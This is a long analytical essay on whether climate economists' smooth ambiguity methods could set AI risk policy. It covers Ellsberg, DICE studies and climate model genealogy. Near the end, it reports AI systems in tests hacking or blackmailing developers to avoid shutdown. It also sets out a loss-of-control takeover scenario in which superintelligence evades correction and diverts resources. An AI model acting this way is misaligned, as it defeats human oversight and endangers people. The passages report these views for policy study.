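# Using Rival AI Risk Worldviews as Priors: Where the Comparison with Climate Model Ensembles Fails

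## How climate economists decide with a set of rival estimates

Governments often have to set policy to prevent a harm while experts disagree about how likely that harm is. The standard advice from economics is to merge the rival estimates into one probability distribution and pick the policy with the best average result. Some climate economists instead keep the whole set of estimates and choose a policy that is cautious about which one is right. Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) also disagree widely about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so the climate method might also suit AI policy. Whether it would work there depends on what the method needs from the estimates, which its use in climate economics shows.

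Most of the estimates concern climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming that would follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Research groups have published many conflicting probability distributions for this number, using different observations, statistical methods and representations of clouds and other physical processes. Each distribution is a *prior*, a distribution over what might be true, held before further evidence arrives. Economists who keep rival priors separate instead of averaging them into one are working with a *set of priors*. They use the term *ambiguity* for uncertainty about which prior is correct, to distinguish it from chance within a known distribution.

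Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed mix. A bet on the right colour pays $10. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. If they are instead offered a choice between betting on red or yellow and betting on black or yellow, many of the same people prefer black or yellow. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices, because the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the reverse. Both popular bets have a known chance of winning, one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow. Daniel Ellsberg published examples of this kind in 1961. Economists call the attitude behind these choices *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of options whose expected value varies widely across the priors in the set.

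People have long disagreed about whether such choices are reasonable. The choices violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived the standard theory of rational choice in 1954. The principle holds that if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. In the urn example, a yellow ball pays the same on both bets of each pair, so the payoff for yellow should not affect the choice. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people often keep to their choices even after someone has explained the violation to them. A strict Bayesian, who holds that a rational person has one definite probability for every event, can answer that this persistence does not justify the choices. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, accept that following Savage in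 the urn example is perfectly rational. They object instead that his axioms require a policy-maker to assign a definite probability however poor her information, and then to treat it exactly like a probability that has been tested against data.

A climate economist who averages the published estimates of climate sensitivity has to choose the weights largely by judgement. Heal and Millner compare this with election forecasting, where Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight weighted many roughly independent polls by their past accuracy and forecast better than any single poll. Nobody can weight the climate estimates this way, because they share data and assumptions to an extent that nobody can quantify, and because researchers already used the historical temperature record to produce them, so it cannot serve again as a neutral test.

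### Two rules for a set of priors

The simplest way to decide with a set of priors is the *maxmin rule*, for which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied the axioms in 1989. It ranks each policy by its expected utility under the least favourable prior:

V(a) = minₘ EUₘ(a)

Here a is the policy, such as an amount of abatement (cuts in greenhouse gas emissions), and m labels a prior in the set. EUₘ(a) is the expected utility of the policy if prior m is right. In the climate case, this is the average utility over all possible values of climate sensitivity, with each value weighted by its probability under prior m. V(a) is the policy's score, and the decision-maker picks the policy with the highest score.

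In the urn example, suppose the prize has a utility of 1, nothing has a utility of 0, and the set of priors includes every possible mix of black and yellow. Red then scores 1/3 under every prior. Black scores 0 under the maxmin rule, because in the worst case there are no black balls. Black or yellow scores 2/3, and red or yellow only 1/3. The rule therefore reproduces the choices people make. But it is extreme, because only the worst prior counts, so one far-fetched prior in the set can settle the whole decision. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) raise a subtler problem in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*: when a maxmin decision-maker enlarges her set of priors, an observer cannot tell whether she has become less well informed or more timid.

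The rule that they proposed in its place separates the two. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, the published version of the same paper, give it in a general form. For a finite set of priors, it is:

V(a) = Σₘ pₘ φ(EUₘ(a))

In this formula, known as the *smooth ambiguity model*, a, m and EUₘ(a) mean what they did before, and Σₘ is a sum over all the priors. The *second-order weight* pₘ is the decision-maker's degree of belief that prior m is the right one, and the weights add up to 1. φ (phi) is an increasing function that she applies to each expected utility before averaging. If φ is a straight line, the formula gives the same ranking as merging the priors into one distribution. If φ is concave, meaning that its graph flattens as it rises, an improvement under a prior with low expected utility counts for more than an equal improvement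 under a prior with high expected utility. Because pₘ represents her beliefs and the curvature of φ represents her caution, an economist can change either without changing the other.

The urn example can be worked through with just two priors (no black balls, or no yellow ones), a weight of one half on each, and the square root for φ. A bet on red has an expected utility of 1/3 under both priors and scores √(1/3), about 0.58. A bet on black has an expected utility of 0 under one prior and 2/3 under the other. The average is also 1/3, so someone indifferent to ambiguity would value the two bets equally. With the square root, however, the bet on black scores only about 0.41. A bet on black or yellow likewise beats one on red or yellow, by about 0.82 to 0.79. The square root gives the unfavourable prior more influence on each score, but the other prior still counts.

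How much more can be written down. When the decision-maker fine-tunes her policy, each prior carries an adjusted weight

p̂ₘ = pₘ φ′(EUₘ(a)) / Σₙ pₙ φ′(EUₙ(a))

where φ′ is the slope of φ and n runs over the same priors as m. A concave φ is steep where expected utility is low, so gloomy priors gain weight at the expense of cheerful ones, and a more sharply curved φ shifts more of it. Push the curvature to infinity and all the weight lands on the worst prior. The smooth model has then become the maxmin rule, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as its extreme case. The adjusted weights also depend on the policy, since the policy affects how each prior's prospects compare.

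The smooth model still requires someone to choose weights, but it keeps them separate from the probabilities. Climate economists care about this because they see the two as different kinds of knowledge. A published distribution for climate sensitivity comes from assuming that a certain climate model is right and comparing it with data, while the weight on that distribution is somebody's opinion of the model. A decision-maker with a concave φ would always prefer a single well-founded distribution to the same distribution formed by combining disputed ones.

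Not all theorists have accepted the model. Larry Epstein published thought experiments against it in 2010, and its inventors replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012) that it handles them without difficulty. From the start, Klibanoff and colleagues intended the model to cover disagreement among people, which matters more for the question of AI than this exchange does. Their first example of a real decision with several priors is a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, hears a different probability from each, and has some view of how credible each expert is.

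### Twenty distributions in one economic model

Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) applied the smooth model to climate economics in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*. Their priors were 20 published distributions for climate sensitivity that Malte Meinshausen and colleagues had collected, and they gave each a weight of 1/20. They used DICE, William Nordhaus's integrated assessment model, to calculate how warming affects welfare. An integrated assessment model joins a simple climate model to a model of the economy to value climate policies.

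In DICE, a policy is a path of emission cuts over the next two centuries. To score one, Millner and colleagues fix the savings rate at 22 per cent, run DICE once for each of a range of climate sensitivities between 1 and 10 °C, and record the resulting streams of consumption. Each of the 20 distributions assigns its own probabilities to these streams, and so yields its own expected utility for the policy. They then apply φ to each of the 20 expected utilities and average the results to get the policy's score. They did this for business as usual and for a policy that aims to hold carbon dioxide to 560 parts per million, twice its pre-industrial level. The working paper also includes a stricter policy, with a limit of 420 parts per million.

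Millner and colleagues used the utility function U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), where c is consumption and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Their main case has η = 2, which makes all utilities negative, and for negative utilities they set φ(U) = −(−U)^(1+ξ)/(1+ξ). The coefficient ξ (xi) measures ambiguity aversion, with ξ = 0 meaning none. Christian Gollier and Johannes Gierlinger had found values from 5 to 10 plausible given laboratory experiments, so Millner and colleagues treated 10 as typical of an ambiguity-averse person and also tried values up to 50.

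They expressed the results as a gain in consumption. Each policy produces an uneven stream of consumption that is exactly as good as some constant level per person. The policy's gain is the percentage by which that constant level exceeds the one under business as usual.

The size of the gain depends on the *damage function*, the formula in DICE that converts warming into lost output. In Nordhaus's version, 2.5 °C of warming costs 1.7 per cent of world output and 5 °C costs 6.5 per cent. The economist Martin Weitzman thought 6.5 per cent remarkably low, since 5 °C is more than the difference between the present and the coldest part of the last ice age. His alternative agrees with Nordhaus's at 2.5 °C and is still mild at 3.5 °C, where the loss is 5.1 per cent, but it then climbs steeply, to 9 per cent at 4 °C and 25 per cent at 5 °C. Millner and colleagues used both functions. Economists calibrate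 such functions at modest warming and extrapolate, so there is little evidence for either at high temperatures.

With the mild damages, ambiguity aversion hardly matters. As ξ goes from 0 to 50, the gain from the 560 limit rises from 0.63 to 0.76 per cent. The gain from the 420 limit nearly triples, from 0.09 to 0.25 per cent, but the change in consumption is still tiny. Ambiguity aversion matters much more with the steep damages. *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2012), the journal version, reports that the gain from the 560 limit rises from about 20 per cent at ξ = 0 to about 45 per cent at ξ = 10.

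| | Nordhaus's damages (DICE) | Weitzman's damages |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost at 2.5 °C | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Output lost at 5 °C | 6.5% | 25% |
| Gain from the 560 limit, no ambiguity aversion | 0.63% | about 20% |
| Gain from the 560 limit, with ambiguity aversion | 0.76% (ξ = 50) | about 45% (ξ = 10) |

All the gains in the table are calculated with η = 2 and with people's future utility discounted at 0.1 per cent a year. The journal version repeats the exercise with Nordhaus's preferred rate of 1.5 per cent, and the contrast remains. Under steep damages, going from no ambiguity aversion to ξ = 10 changes the answer about as much as changing η, a parameter that climate economists have argued about at length. If ξ rises further, the gain levels off. By then the worst prior under each policy carries nearly all the weight, and the smooth model behaves like the maxmin rule.

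The reason for the contrast lies in the tails. The 20 distributions differ most consequentially in the probability they give to very high climate sensitivity. With mild damages even a very hot world is nearly as rich as a cool one, so 20 different opinions about the chance of a hot world yield 20 nearly equal expected utilities, and there is little for ambiguity aversion to act on. Steep damages pull the expected utilities apart. Millner and colleagues illustrate the point with a formula, due to Christian Traeger and to Gollier and Gierlinger, for the rate ρ at which a planner should discount future consumption:

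ρ = δ + ημ − (η²/2)(σ² + σ₀²) − ξ|1 − η²|σ₀²/2

In this formula, δ is the yearly discount on utility, μ is the expected growth of consumption, σ² is the variance of growth within any one prior, and σ₀² is the variance of average growth across priors. Ambiguity aversion appears only in the last term, where it multiplies σ₀². If the priors all imply about the same growth, this term vanishes whatever the value of ξ. It also vanishes at η = 1, where the simulated curves with and without ambiguity aversion meet. The formula assumes a simpler economy than DICE does, so it explains the pattern in the simulations but doesn't predict the exact figures.

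These results can be read as a strong case for the method, and Millner and colleagues conclude that economists who ignore ambiguity may badly understate the value of cutting emissions. But the table also shows that the damage function affects the results more than any other input in the study. Switching from Nordhaus's damages to Weitzman's multiplies the gain about thirtyfold, even without ambiguity aversion. The set of priors leaves out this uncertainty about damages because nobody had credible probability distributions for it. Millner and colleagues acknowledge the irony that they could formally model only the least ambiguous of the big uncertainties.

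The equal weights are open to question too. In the working paper, Millner and colleagues say they chose them because they could not tell better estimates from worse. They do not find the principle of insufficient reason, which gives possibilities equal probability when nobody has grounds to favour one, a satisfactory method for setting weights. In their view, second-order weights are a basic part of a decision-maker's beliefs and should be elicited by rigorous questioning. They expect that experts on the estimates would prefer other weights. Their list of sources, legible in a later working version, shows that the 20 distributions come from 16 studies, four of which supplied two versions each, with different statistical starting points. Forest is the lead author of two of those four studies, so Forest's work holds a fifth of the total weight. A decision-maker who is unsure of her weights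 might also want a set of rival weightings, then weights on those, and so on without end. Millner and colleagues write that this regress leaves them "a little uneasy".

Millner and colleagues also only compared policies taken from Nordhaus, and did not solve for the best policy. A full solution would have to track how each new temperature reading changes all the distributions and weights, which by their count would add 59 variables to the problem. They instead computed two extreme cases, one in which people learn the right prior after a single 30-year step and one in which people never learn anything. When damages are mild, the two cases give almost the same answer. In both, more ambiguity aversion made the emission limits more valuable, although the paper also shows that in other set-ups it can favor less abatement.

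Other economists have since extended this approach. In 2015, Laurent Drouet and colleagues added rival estimates of damages and of the cost of abatement. Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, combine the smooth model and DICE with dynamic programming, a technique for finding the best sequence of decisions over time. Van der Ploeg (2017) departs furthest from the original design, using whole models as the rivals instead of distributions for one number. He uses DICE, two other integrated assessment models called FUND and PAGE, and a fourth model in which temperature does not affect the economy, to represent the view of climate sceptics.

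### Replacing climate models with AI camps

In the proposed transfer to AI risk, an *AI camp*, a group of experts who share an account of how AI could or could not cause catastrophe, replaces a climate sensitivity distribution. A restriction on AI, such as a licensing rule or a pause in training larger systems, replaces abatement, and the benefits it delays or forgoes replace abatement costs. EUₘ(a) becomes the expected utility of restriction a if camp m is right, pₘ becomes the government's confidence in that camp, and φ has the same role as before. The approach is appealing when camps are as far apart as the two in a Forecasting Research Institute project, whose median forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. An official would struggle to defend any particular number in between. With the smooth model she need not announce one, though she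 still has to say how far she trusts each camp.

Very little work has applied ambiguity models to existential risk of any kind, and no published study appears to have applied the smooth model to AI camps. The nearest work concerns individual donors. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, a philosophy paper, considers extensions of Savage's theory that allow for a donor's attitudes to risk and ambiguity. Informal work in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good, has used a relative of the maxmin rule to compare efforts against existential risk with nearer and surer projects. Under this rule, a donor should favour the effort against existential risk as a safe bet if she is sure it would succeed but unsure whether it is needed, and favour the surer project if she is sure the effort is needed but unsure whether it would succeed.

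### What the method takes as given

The study by Millner and colleagues was possible because the climate problem already had five convenient features, none of which comes from the formulas.

1. The priors share their outcomes. All 20 distributions describe the same number, and DICE converts every value of that number into consumption on a single scale. Without a common scale there would be no sense in adding the 20 expected utilities together.

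2. The direction of the policy's effect is known. Under every distribution, lower emissions mean less warming. The distributions differ over how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, and so over how much good it does to avoid one.

3. Policy does not alter the states. In Savage's theory a state is a full account of how the world might turn out to be, and a choice determines only what happens to people in each state. Climate sensitivity fits this well. Cutting emissions changes how far the planet warms, but it leaves the planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide where it was, and the probabilities in the 20 distributions are the same for every policy.

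4. Evidence can reweight the set. A few more decades of temperature readings would bear on all 20 distributions at once, and would raise the weight of some and lower that of others. The two extremes that Millner and colleagues computed are guesses about the speed of this process.

5. The probabilities come from models. Behind each distribution stands a stated description of the climate, a body of observations and a statistical method, and another scientist can take any of them and check what follows.

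## What rival climate models share and where they differ

Experts can disagree about the size of a quantity in an agreed set of relations, which is a *parametric disagreement*, or about which causes, variables and relations belong in the account at all, which is a *structural disagreement*. Climate science has both kinds, and in climate economics the structural kind is harder to contain. The 20 distributions can give the impression that climate scientists agree about the physics and differ only over one quantity, and the economists who work with the distributions encourage this view. Millner and colleagues, for example, consider broad principles such as the laws of thermodynamics and the fact that carbon dioxide traps outgoing heat to be beyond dispute, and locate the ambiguity in the detailed predictions that scientists get from models.

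### How a climate model works

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and the oceans into a grid of boxes. A computer calculates, over many short time steps, how much air, water and energy moves between neighbouring boxes. The equations come from fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and they conserve mass and energy. Other parts of the model calculate how sunlight enters the atmosphere and how heat radiation leaves it. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, dates the approach to the 1950s, when digital computers first let scientists simulate the general circulation of the atmosphere. Over the following decades, modellers added ocean currents, clouds and rain, evaporation from the land and the melting of polar ice.

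Most clouds are much smaller than a grid box, so the model cannot calculate their motion directly. Modellers instead add a *parameterization*, a formula that estimates the combined effect of small-scale processes from the average conditions in the box. One such formula needs a threshold size at which ice crystals in a cloud become snow. Turbulence and ocean mixing also need parameterizations. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) separates these formulas from the dynamical core, which solves the large-scale equations. Modelling groups largely agree about the physics in the core but, as Heal and Millner point out, they represent clouds differently because nobody understands cloud physics well enough to settle on one approach.

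The choice affects climate sensitivity through feedback. Clouds reflect sunlight and also trap heat, so if warming changes the clouds, the change adds to the warming or subtracts from it. A standard approximation shows how much this can matter:

S = F / (−λ)

Climate sensitivity, S, equals −F/λ. F is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that a doubling of carbon dioxide keeps in the climate system. λ (lambda) is the change in the planet's energy balance for each degree of warming, and it is negative because a warmer planet radiates more heat to space. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) gives average values for the most recent completed round of international model comparisons. The extra radiation contributes −3.28 to λ. Water vapour, a greenhouse gas that increases with warming, contributes +1.82. Changes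 in how temperature falls with height contribute −0.49, the loss of reflective snow and ice +0.44, and clouds +0.42. With a small residual, λ totals −1.02. F is 3.52, so S is about 3.4 °C.

If the cloud term were zero, the same sum would give 2.4 °C, and if it were twice as large, 5.8 °C. Increasing the cloud term therefore raises sensitivity more than an equal decrease lowers it. This is one reason published distributions for climate sensitivity have long upper tails, where the differences among the 20 priors mattered most. Sensitivity varied over a similar range, from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, across 27 of the models in that round, and Kuma and colleagues attribute most of the spread to clouds. Hill, Finney and Zelinka (2025), in *Cloud Feedback Uncertainty in the Equatorial Pacific Across CMIP6 Models*, also call cloud feedback the largest uncertainty in estimating climate sensitivity.

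*Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* (2026) reports that 40 years of ever-larger simulations have not reduced the spread in cloud feedback or climate sensitivity, although other evidence has helped to narrow the range. Many modellers have expected finer grids to reduce the spread. Some groups now use AI for the small-scale processes. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes CliMA, a project whose model keeps the equations for radiation and for the conservation of mass and energy, and uses machine learning to represent the turbulent exchange of air between clouds and their surroundings. The developers fit this component to indirect evidence, such as satellite measurements of cloud cover. The fit leaves a range of plausible versions, which they can run forward to obtain a new distribution for climate sensitivity.

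### Changing the settings and changing the model

A *climate model ensemble* is a collection of climate simulations, run by different groups or with different settings, that researchers compare. When they vary only the settings, or parameters, of one model, they produce a *perturbed parameter ensemble*, whose members disagree only because their parameter values differ. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) examines an ensemble of 100 simulations from a version of CAM6, an American atmosphere model. All 100 have the same core but use different values for 34 parameters. Researchers compare such simulations with observations to find which values fit best.

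Some mismatches between a model and observations remain whatever values its parameters take. Yang and colleagues call this *structural error* and trace it to missing processes, simplified dynamics and formulas of the wrong form. It may appear as an observation outside the ensemble's range, or as a trade-off in which settings that improve temperature make rainfall worse. A common response is to tolerate larger mismatches, but in their experiments this biased the estimated parameters towards values that compensated for the model's faults. They prefer to exclude from the fitting any variable that the model cannot match. This method found settings that outperformed the standard version of CAM6 on several measures.

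Even within a single model, it can be hard to tell whether an error comes from the parameter values or from the model's structure. If observations confine each of five parameters to 5 per cent of its original range, the acceptable combinations fill only about three ten-millionths of the space, and a search through a million random combinations would probably find none. A researcher could easily conclude that the model's structure was wrong when she had not searched densely enough.

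The main ensembles that compare models of different design come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments with the same inputs. More than 30 centres expect to contribute to its seventh round, according to Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, traces the differences between models to practical choices about how to put the equations on a grid and solve them, and to the approximations for clouds and for the transfer of heat between land and air. These differences are structural, but each model also has its own parameter values, so comparing models mixes structural disagreement with disagreement over parameters. Even a single cloud scheme contains both uncertain parameters and structural assumptions,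 as *Understanding Perturbed Parameter Ensemble Sensitivities Using A Contrastive Learning Approach* (2026) notes. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that nobody has been able to pick out a best model from the historical record.

"Shared physics, different parameters" thus accurately describes an ensemble like the one from CAM6. It also fits the large-scale equations of the CMIP models, but not their treatment of clouds, where even the form of the relations varies. Economists can usually ignore this difference because of the way modellers measure sensitivity. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research centre, describes the procedure in a brief on model genealogy: researchers abruptly quadruple the carbon dioxide in a model and record the temperature change over 150 simulated years, because waiting for the climate to settle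 would take thousands. Every group can do this however its model represents clouds, and the resulting numbers mean nearly the same thing. An economist can then put such a number into DICE, which turns a structural disagreement among physicists into a disagreement about the value of a parameter.

The economist does lose information this way. Two models with the same sensitivity may put the rain in different places, which matters to farmers but makes no difference in DICE, because DICE calculates damages from global temperature alone. The slogan therefore holds much better for her purposes than for the physics, and only because the physicists' models, despite their different structures, all produce the quantity she needs.

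### Models with common ancestors

Climate modelling groups have borrowed from one another for decades, so similar results from 30 groups are weaker evidence than they would be if the groups had worked separately. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Knutti, Masson and Gettelman found that most models in a new ensemble were closely tied to their predecessors and that some also exchanged ideas and code with other models. They argued that this interdependence complicates the interpretation of ensembles but "largely goes unnoticed". It may not be apparent from the models' names or nationalities. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (2020) found that an Italian model and a German one gave highly correlated results, possibly because both use the ECHAM atmosphere component.

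Kuma and colleagues traced the models' ancestry directly, from published descriptions. They covered 167 models from 38 institutes or groups of institutes, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and focused on the atmosphere because it accounts for most of the uncertainty about sensitivity. They counted 14 families in an earlier version of the paper and 12 in the published one (2023). In the sixth round of CMIP, three families supplied about 70 per cent of the model runs, up from about half in the two earlier rounds they examined. The families grew large mainly because their code was easy to get. The American CCM code is public, and the European weather centre ECMWF licenses its model widely to partners. Both descend from an early ECMWF model, so by strict ancestry they are one family, but Kuma and colleagues separated them because they split in the 1980s and have become very diverse.

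| Family | Models compared (sixth round) | Sensitivity relative to the average of all models |
|---|---|---|
| CCM (United States) | 17 | spread widely on both sides |
| ECMWF (Europe) | 14 | spread widely on both sides |
| HadAM (United Kingdom) | 6 | all above |
| UCLA (United States) | 5 | all below |
| IPSL (France) | 3 | all above |

Shared code clearly matters in some of these families, but the wide spread in the two largest shows that related models can behave quite differently. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium explains that each group has to tune a borrowed component to work with the rest of its own model, and that this tuning can substantially change the model's behaviour.

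Ancestry can also change the average. Average sensitivity rose by 0.47 °C between the fifth and sixth rounds of CMIP, but the rise shrank to 0.06 °C when Kuma and colleagues gave each founding ancestor equal weight and divided that weight among its descendants. They conclude that the sixth round may contain too many relatives of high-sensitivity models. The close match somewhat overstates the agreement between the rounds, though, because the same reweighting widened the gap between them in F, the energy retained after a doubling of carbon dioxide, and in the size of the net feedback λ. These changes have opposite effects on sensitivity and largely cancel.

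Statistics shows why relatives are a problem for anyone who counts agreement as evidence. If the errors of n models each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho), the error of their average has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Suppose each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. If ρ = 0, adding models drives the variance of their average error towards zero. If ρ is positive, that variance never falls below ρσ², however many models are added. At ρ = 0.5, an average of 24 models is slightly less accurate than an average of two independent ones. Real ensembles probably do better than this. Pennell and Reichler estimated in 2011, from similarities in the models' errors, that an ensemble of 24 models contained the equivalent of about eight independent ones. Jewson and Hawkins concluded in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity,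 and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) that shared defects probably make an ensemble's spread narrower than the real uncertainty.

Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that good models should resemble one another wherever observations have settled the physics. Two models can share the equations of fluid motion, for example, without counting one opinion twice. Dependence becomes a problem where observations are weak and modellers have copied a guess from one model to another, as can happen with clouds.

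Correlated errors do not prove that such copying has occurred, either. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a view on which the real climate and the models are all draws from one distribution. On this view, each model's error is its result minus the same observed climate, and that shared subtraction alone gives the errors of independent models a correlation of 0.5. Many statisticians have instead assumed that each model gives the truth plus its own separate error. The average of a large ensemble should then converge on the observed climate, but in an earlier CMIP ensemble it did not. Code genealogies reveal borrowing that correlated errors alone cannot establish.

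CMIP accepts models from institutions that have the resources and the wish to take part, so an ensemble is not a random sample of the models that scientists could have built. Researchers call it an "ensemble of opportunity". *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) also uses Parker's phrase "a collection of best guesses". Each group tries to build the most accurate model it can, so hardly any group builds one to represent a possibility that is unlikely but can't be ruled out. A sample suitable for policy would include such models in proportion to their plausibility.

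Reweighting does not fully solve the problem. Researchers who favour models that match past observations may reward errors that happen to cancel. Penalising related models may penalise one that other groups copied for its quality, and favouring diversity gives outliers too much influence. Manski quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as finding "no universal, robust method" for weighting models. Climate scientists have nevertheless begun to move away from equal weights.

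Duplicate entries in an ensemble distort the smooth ambiguity model if the decision-maker gives every entry the same second-order weight, because widely reused code then counts for more with each copy. They do not affect the maxmin rule, because a second copy of a prior does not change which prior is worst. But maxmin depends entirely on the extremes, where a collection of best guesses is least reliable, so changing rules does not solve the problem of shared ancestry.

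### The economic half of the problem

A government can use a physical model to estimate how much warming to expect from its emissions, but not what the warming will cost. Integrated assessment models also estimate the cost. Manski describes their usual components as equations that relate emissions to temperature, a damage function, and an abatement cost function. The equations are based on earth scientists' research, but economists have to supply the two functions.

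The climate parts of these models are much better supported than the economic parts. Scientists have tested the principles behind climate models in many other applications. Heal and Millner call the treatment of damages, growth and technical change "largely ad hoc", and say it owes more to convenience and precedent than to predictive success. Modellers supply much of it as assumptions rather than deriving it from a theory of the economy. In DICE, these assumptions include the future paths of productivity, population and abatement costs. In PAGE and FUND, they include the whole baseline path of world output.

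Historical data are little help in checking these choices. The world has warmed only slightly since the industrial revolution, so the effect on economic growth is very hard to detect. Economists have good evidence that unusually hot years affect output, but it comes from about 50 years in which the climate was roughly stable. Heal and Millner also warn that a model can reproduce the last century of growth without capturing what will drive growth in the next century.

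Some of the disagreement is fully structural. Temperature shocks appear to affect both the level of output and its growth rate, and a modeller has to decide which of these effects to include. If warming keeps an economy's output 1 per cent below what it would otherwise have been, the economy is still 1 per cent poorer after a century. If warming instead cuts annual growth from 2 to 1.9 per cent, the economy is about 9 per cent poorer by then, and the gap is still widening. Adjusting the size of the first effect cannot turn it into the second, because they are different relations between temperature and wealth. The choice between Nordhaus's and Weitzman's damage functions had a large effect, but it did not involve this decision.

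Other disputes are about values. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a unit of utility a century from now counts for about 90 per cent of one today, and at 1.5 per cent it counts for about 23 per cent. Data cannot settle which rate is right, at least if the rate expresses how much the present generation ought to care about later ones. Heal and Millner mention similar disputes over inequality, population change and catastrophe, and think it is wrong to call such disputes uncertainties. Value disputes do not fit naturally into a set of priors, because a prior describes what might be true.

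Climate economists have also done less than climate scientists to compare rival models systematically. Manski writes that they have generally not built multi-model ensembles and have instead reported differing findings from separate studies. Van der Ploeg's comparison of whole integrated assessment models is one exception. Another is a 2022 study by DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, which accounted for both rival climate models and a range of discount rates but left out uncertainty about the damage and abatement cost functions.

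Public argument about climate policy is less orderly still. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy released a report by five scientists known as contrarians, who accepted that the planet is warming but disputed the causes and suggested that the economic damage might be smaller than commonly believed. Two months later a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had become even stronger. According to Manski, the committee cited no contrarian research and did not discuss the cost of cutting emissions. He calls such exchanges "dueling certitudes", meaning contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions.

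Integrated assessment is a closer comparison for AI risk than physical climate modelling is. Anyone describing how AI could cause a catastrophe has to predict how companies, governments and new technologies will behave in unprecedented conditions, with no law like the conservation of energy that every such prediction must satisfy. Economists who forecast a century of growth and technical change are in a similar position, and they have still used their models to value policies. A critic who rejects applying ensemble methods to AI risk only because the rival camps lack shared, well-tested laws would have to reject much of climate economics too. The analogy is imperfect because economists can at least observe how ordinary hot years affect output.

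The economic models still share a frame for the decision. They all judge policies by expected utility, which Millner and colleagues call a "common welfare-analytic core". They also have the same policy lever, emissions, and the same chain from emissions through temperature to costs and benefits. DICE can search for the best emissions path, while PAGE scores paths that someone else has chosen, but both can score the same path. Even van der Ploeg's model for climate sceptics has this chain, with the effect of temperature on the economy set to zero. Abatement in that model therefore has a cost but no benefit, and a planner can compare that cost directly with the benefits that the other models predict.

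## What rival AI camps disagree about

The climate sceptics in van der Ploeg's study accept the same causal chain as everyone else but set one link in it to zero. AI sceptics seldom disagree so narrowly. Many think that people who fear a catastrophe have misunderstood what AI is, and some experts who do fear one have a very different catastrophe in mind. Much of the recent writing comes from three camps.

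### Losing control of AI

People in the loss-of-control camp fear that AI systems will pursue goals nobody meant to give them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call the core of this case the problem of power-seeking. The argument is that an advanced system would be likely to seek power in pursuit of its goals, that it might get that power, and that a catastrophe could follow.

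Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), describe the steps. AI companies automate their own research, and progress speeds up dramatically. They soon build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain. Nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, the technical problem of making such a system act on its operators' goals. The system outmanoeuvres every attempt to correct it. Most goals it might have would take a lot of energy and computing hardware, so it eventually diverts resources that people need to stay alive. People could never regain control and try again.

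In some versions, humans lose control gradually. Companies and armies hand one decision after another to AI because their competitors are doing so, until switching it off would do them too much harm. Members of the camp also point to tests in which current systems hacked or blackmailed their developers to avoid being shut down, though these systems are not capable enough to succeed outside a test. Amadori and colleagues all work at ControlAI or Conjecture, two organisations that warn of extinction from superintelligence, so this camp is the only one they describe as members.

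### A technology that spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They see more steps between a new capability and its effects: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each step can only go so fast. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had not redesigned their factories around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn on real roads any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, and they think people can stay in control of it throughout.

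Narayanan and Kapoor reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future", but they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their description, the loss-of-control camp fears that greater capability will give AI systems power, and that this power will lead to a loss of control. They think that camp has given up on preventing the first step and hopes to make powerful systems benevolent, whereas they would rather keep AI systems from acquiring that much power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard. They treat a misaligned system as a faulty product that people have to contain, not as a rival to humanity.

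In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on rapid technical progress than they did before. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They still think that the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI changes society.

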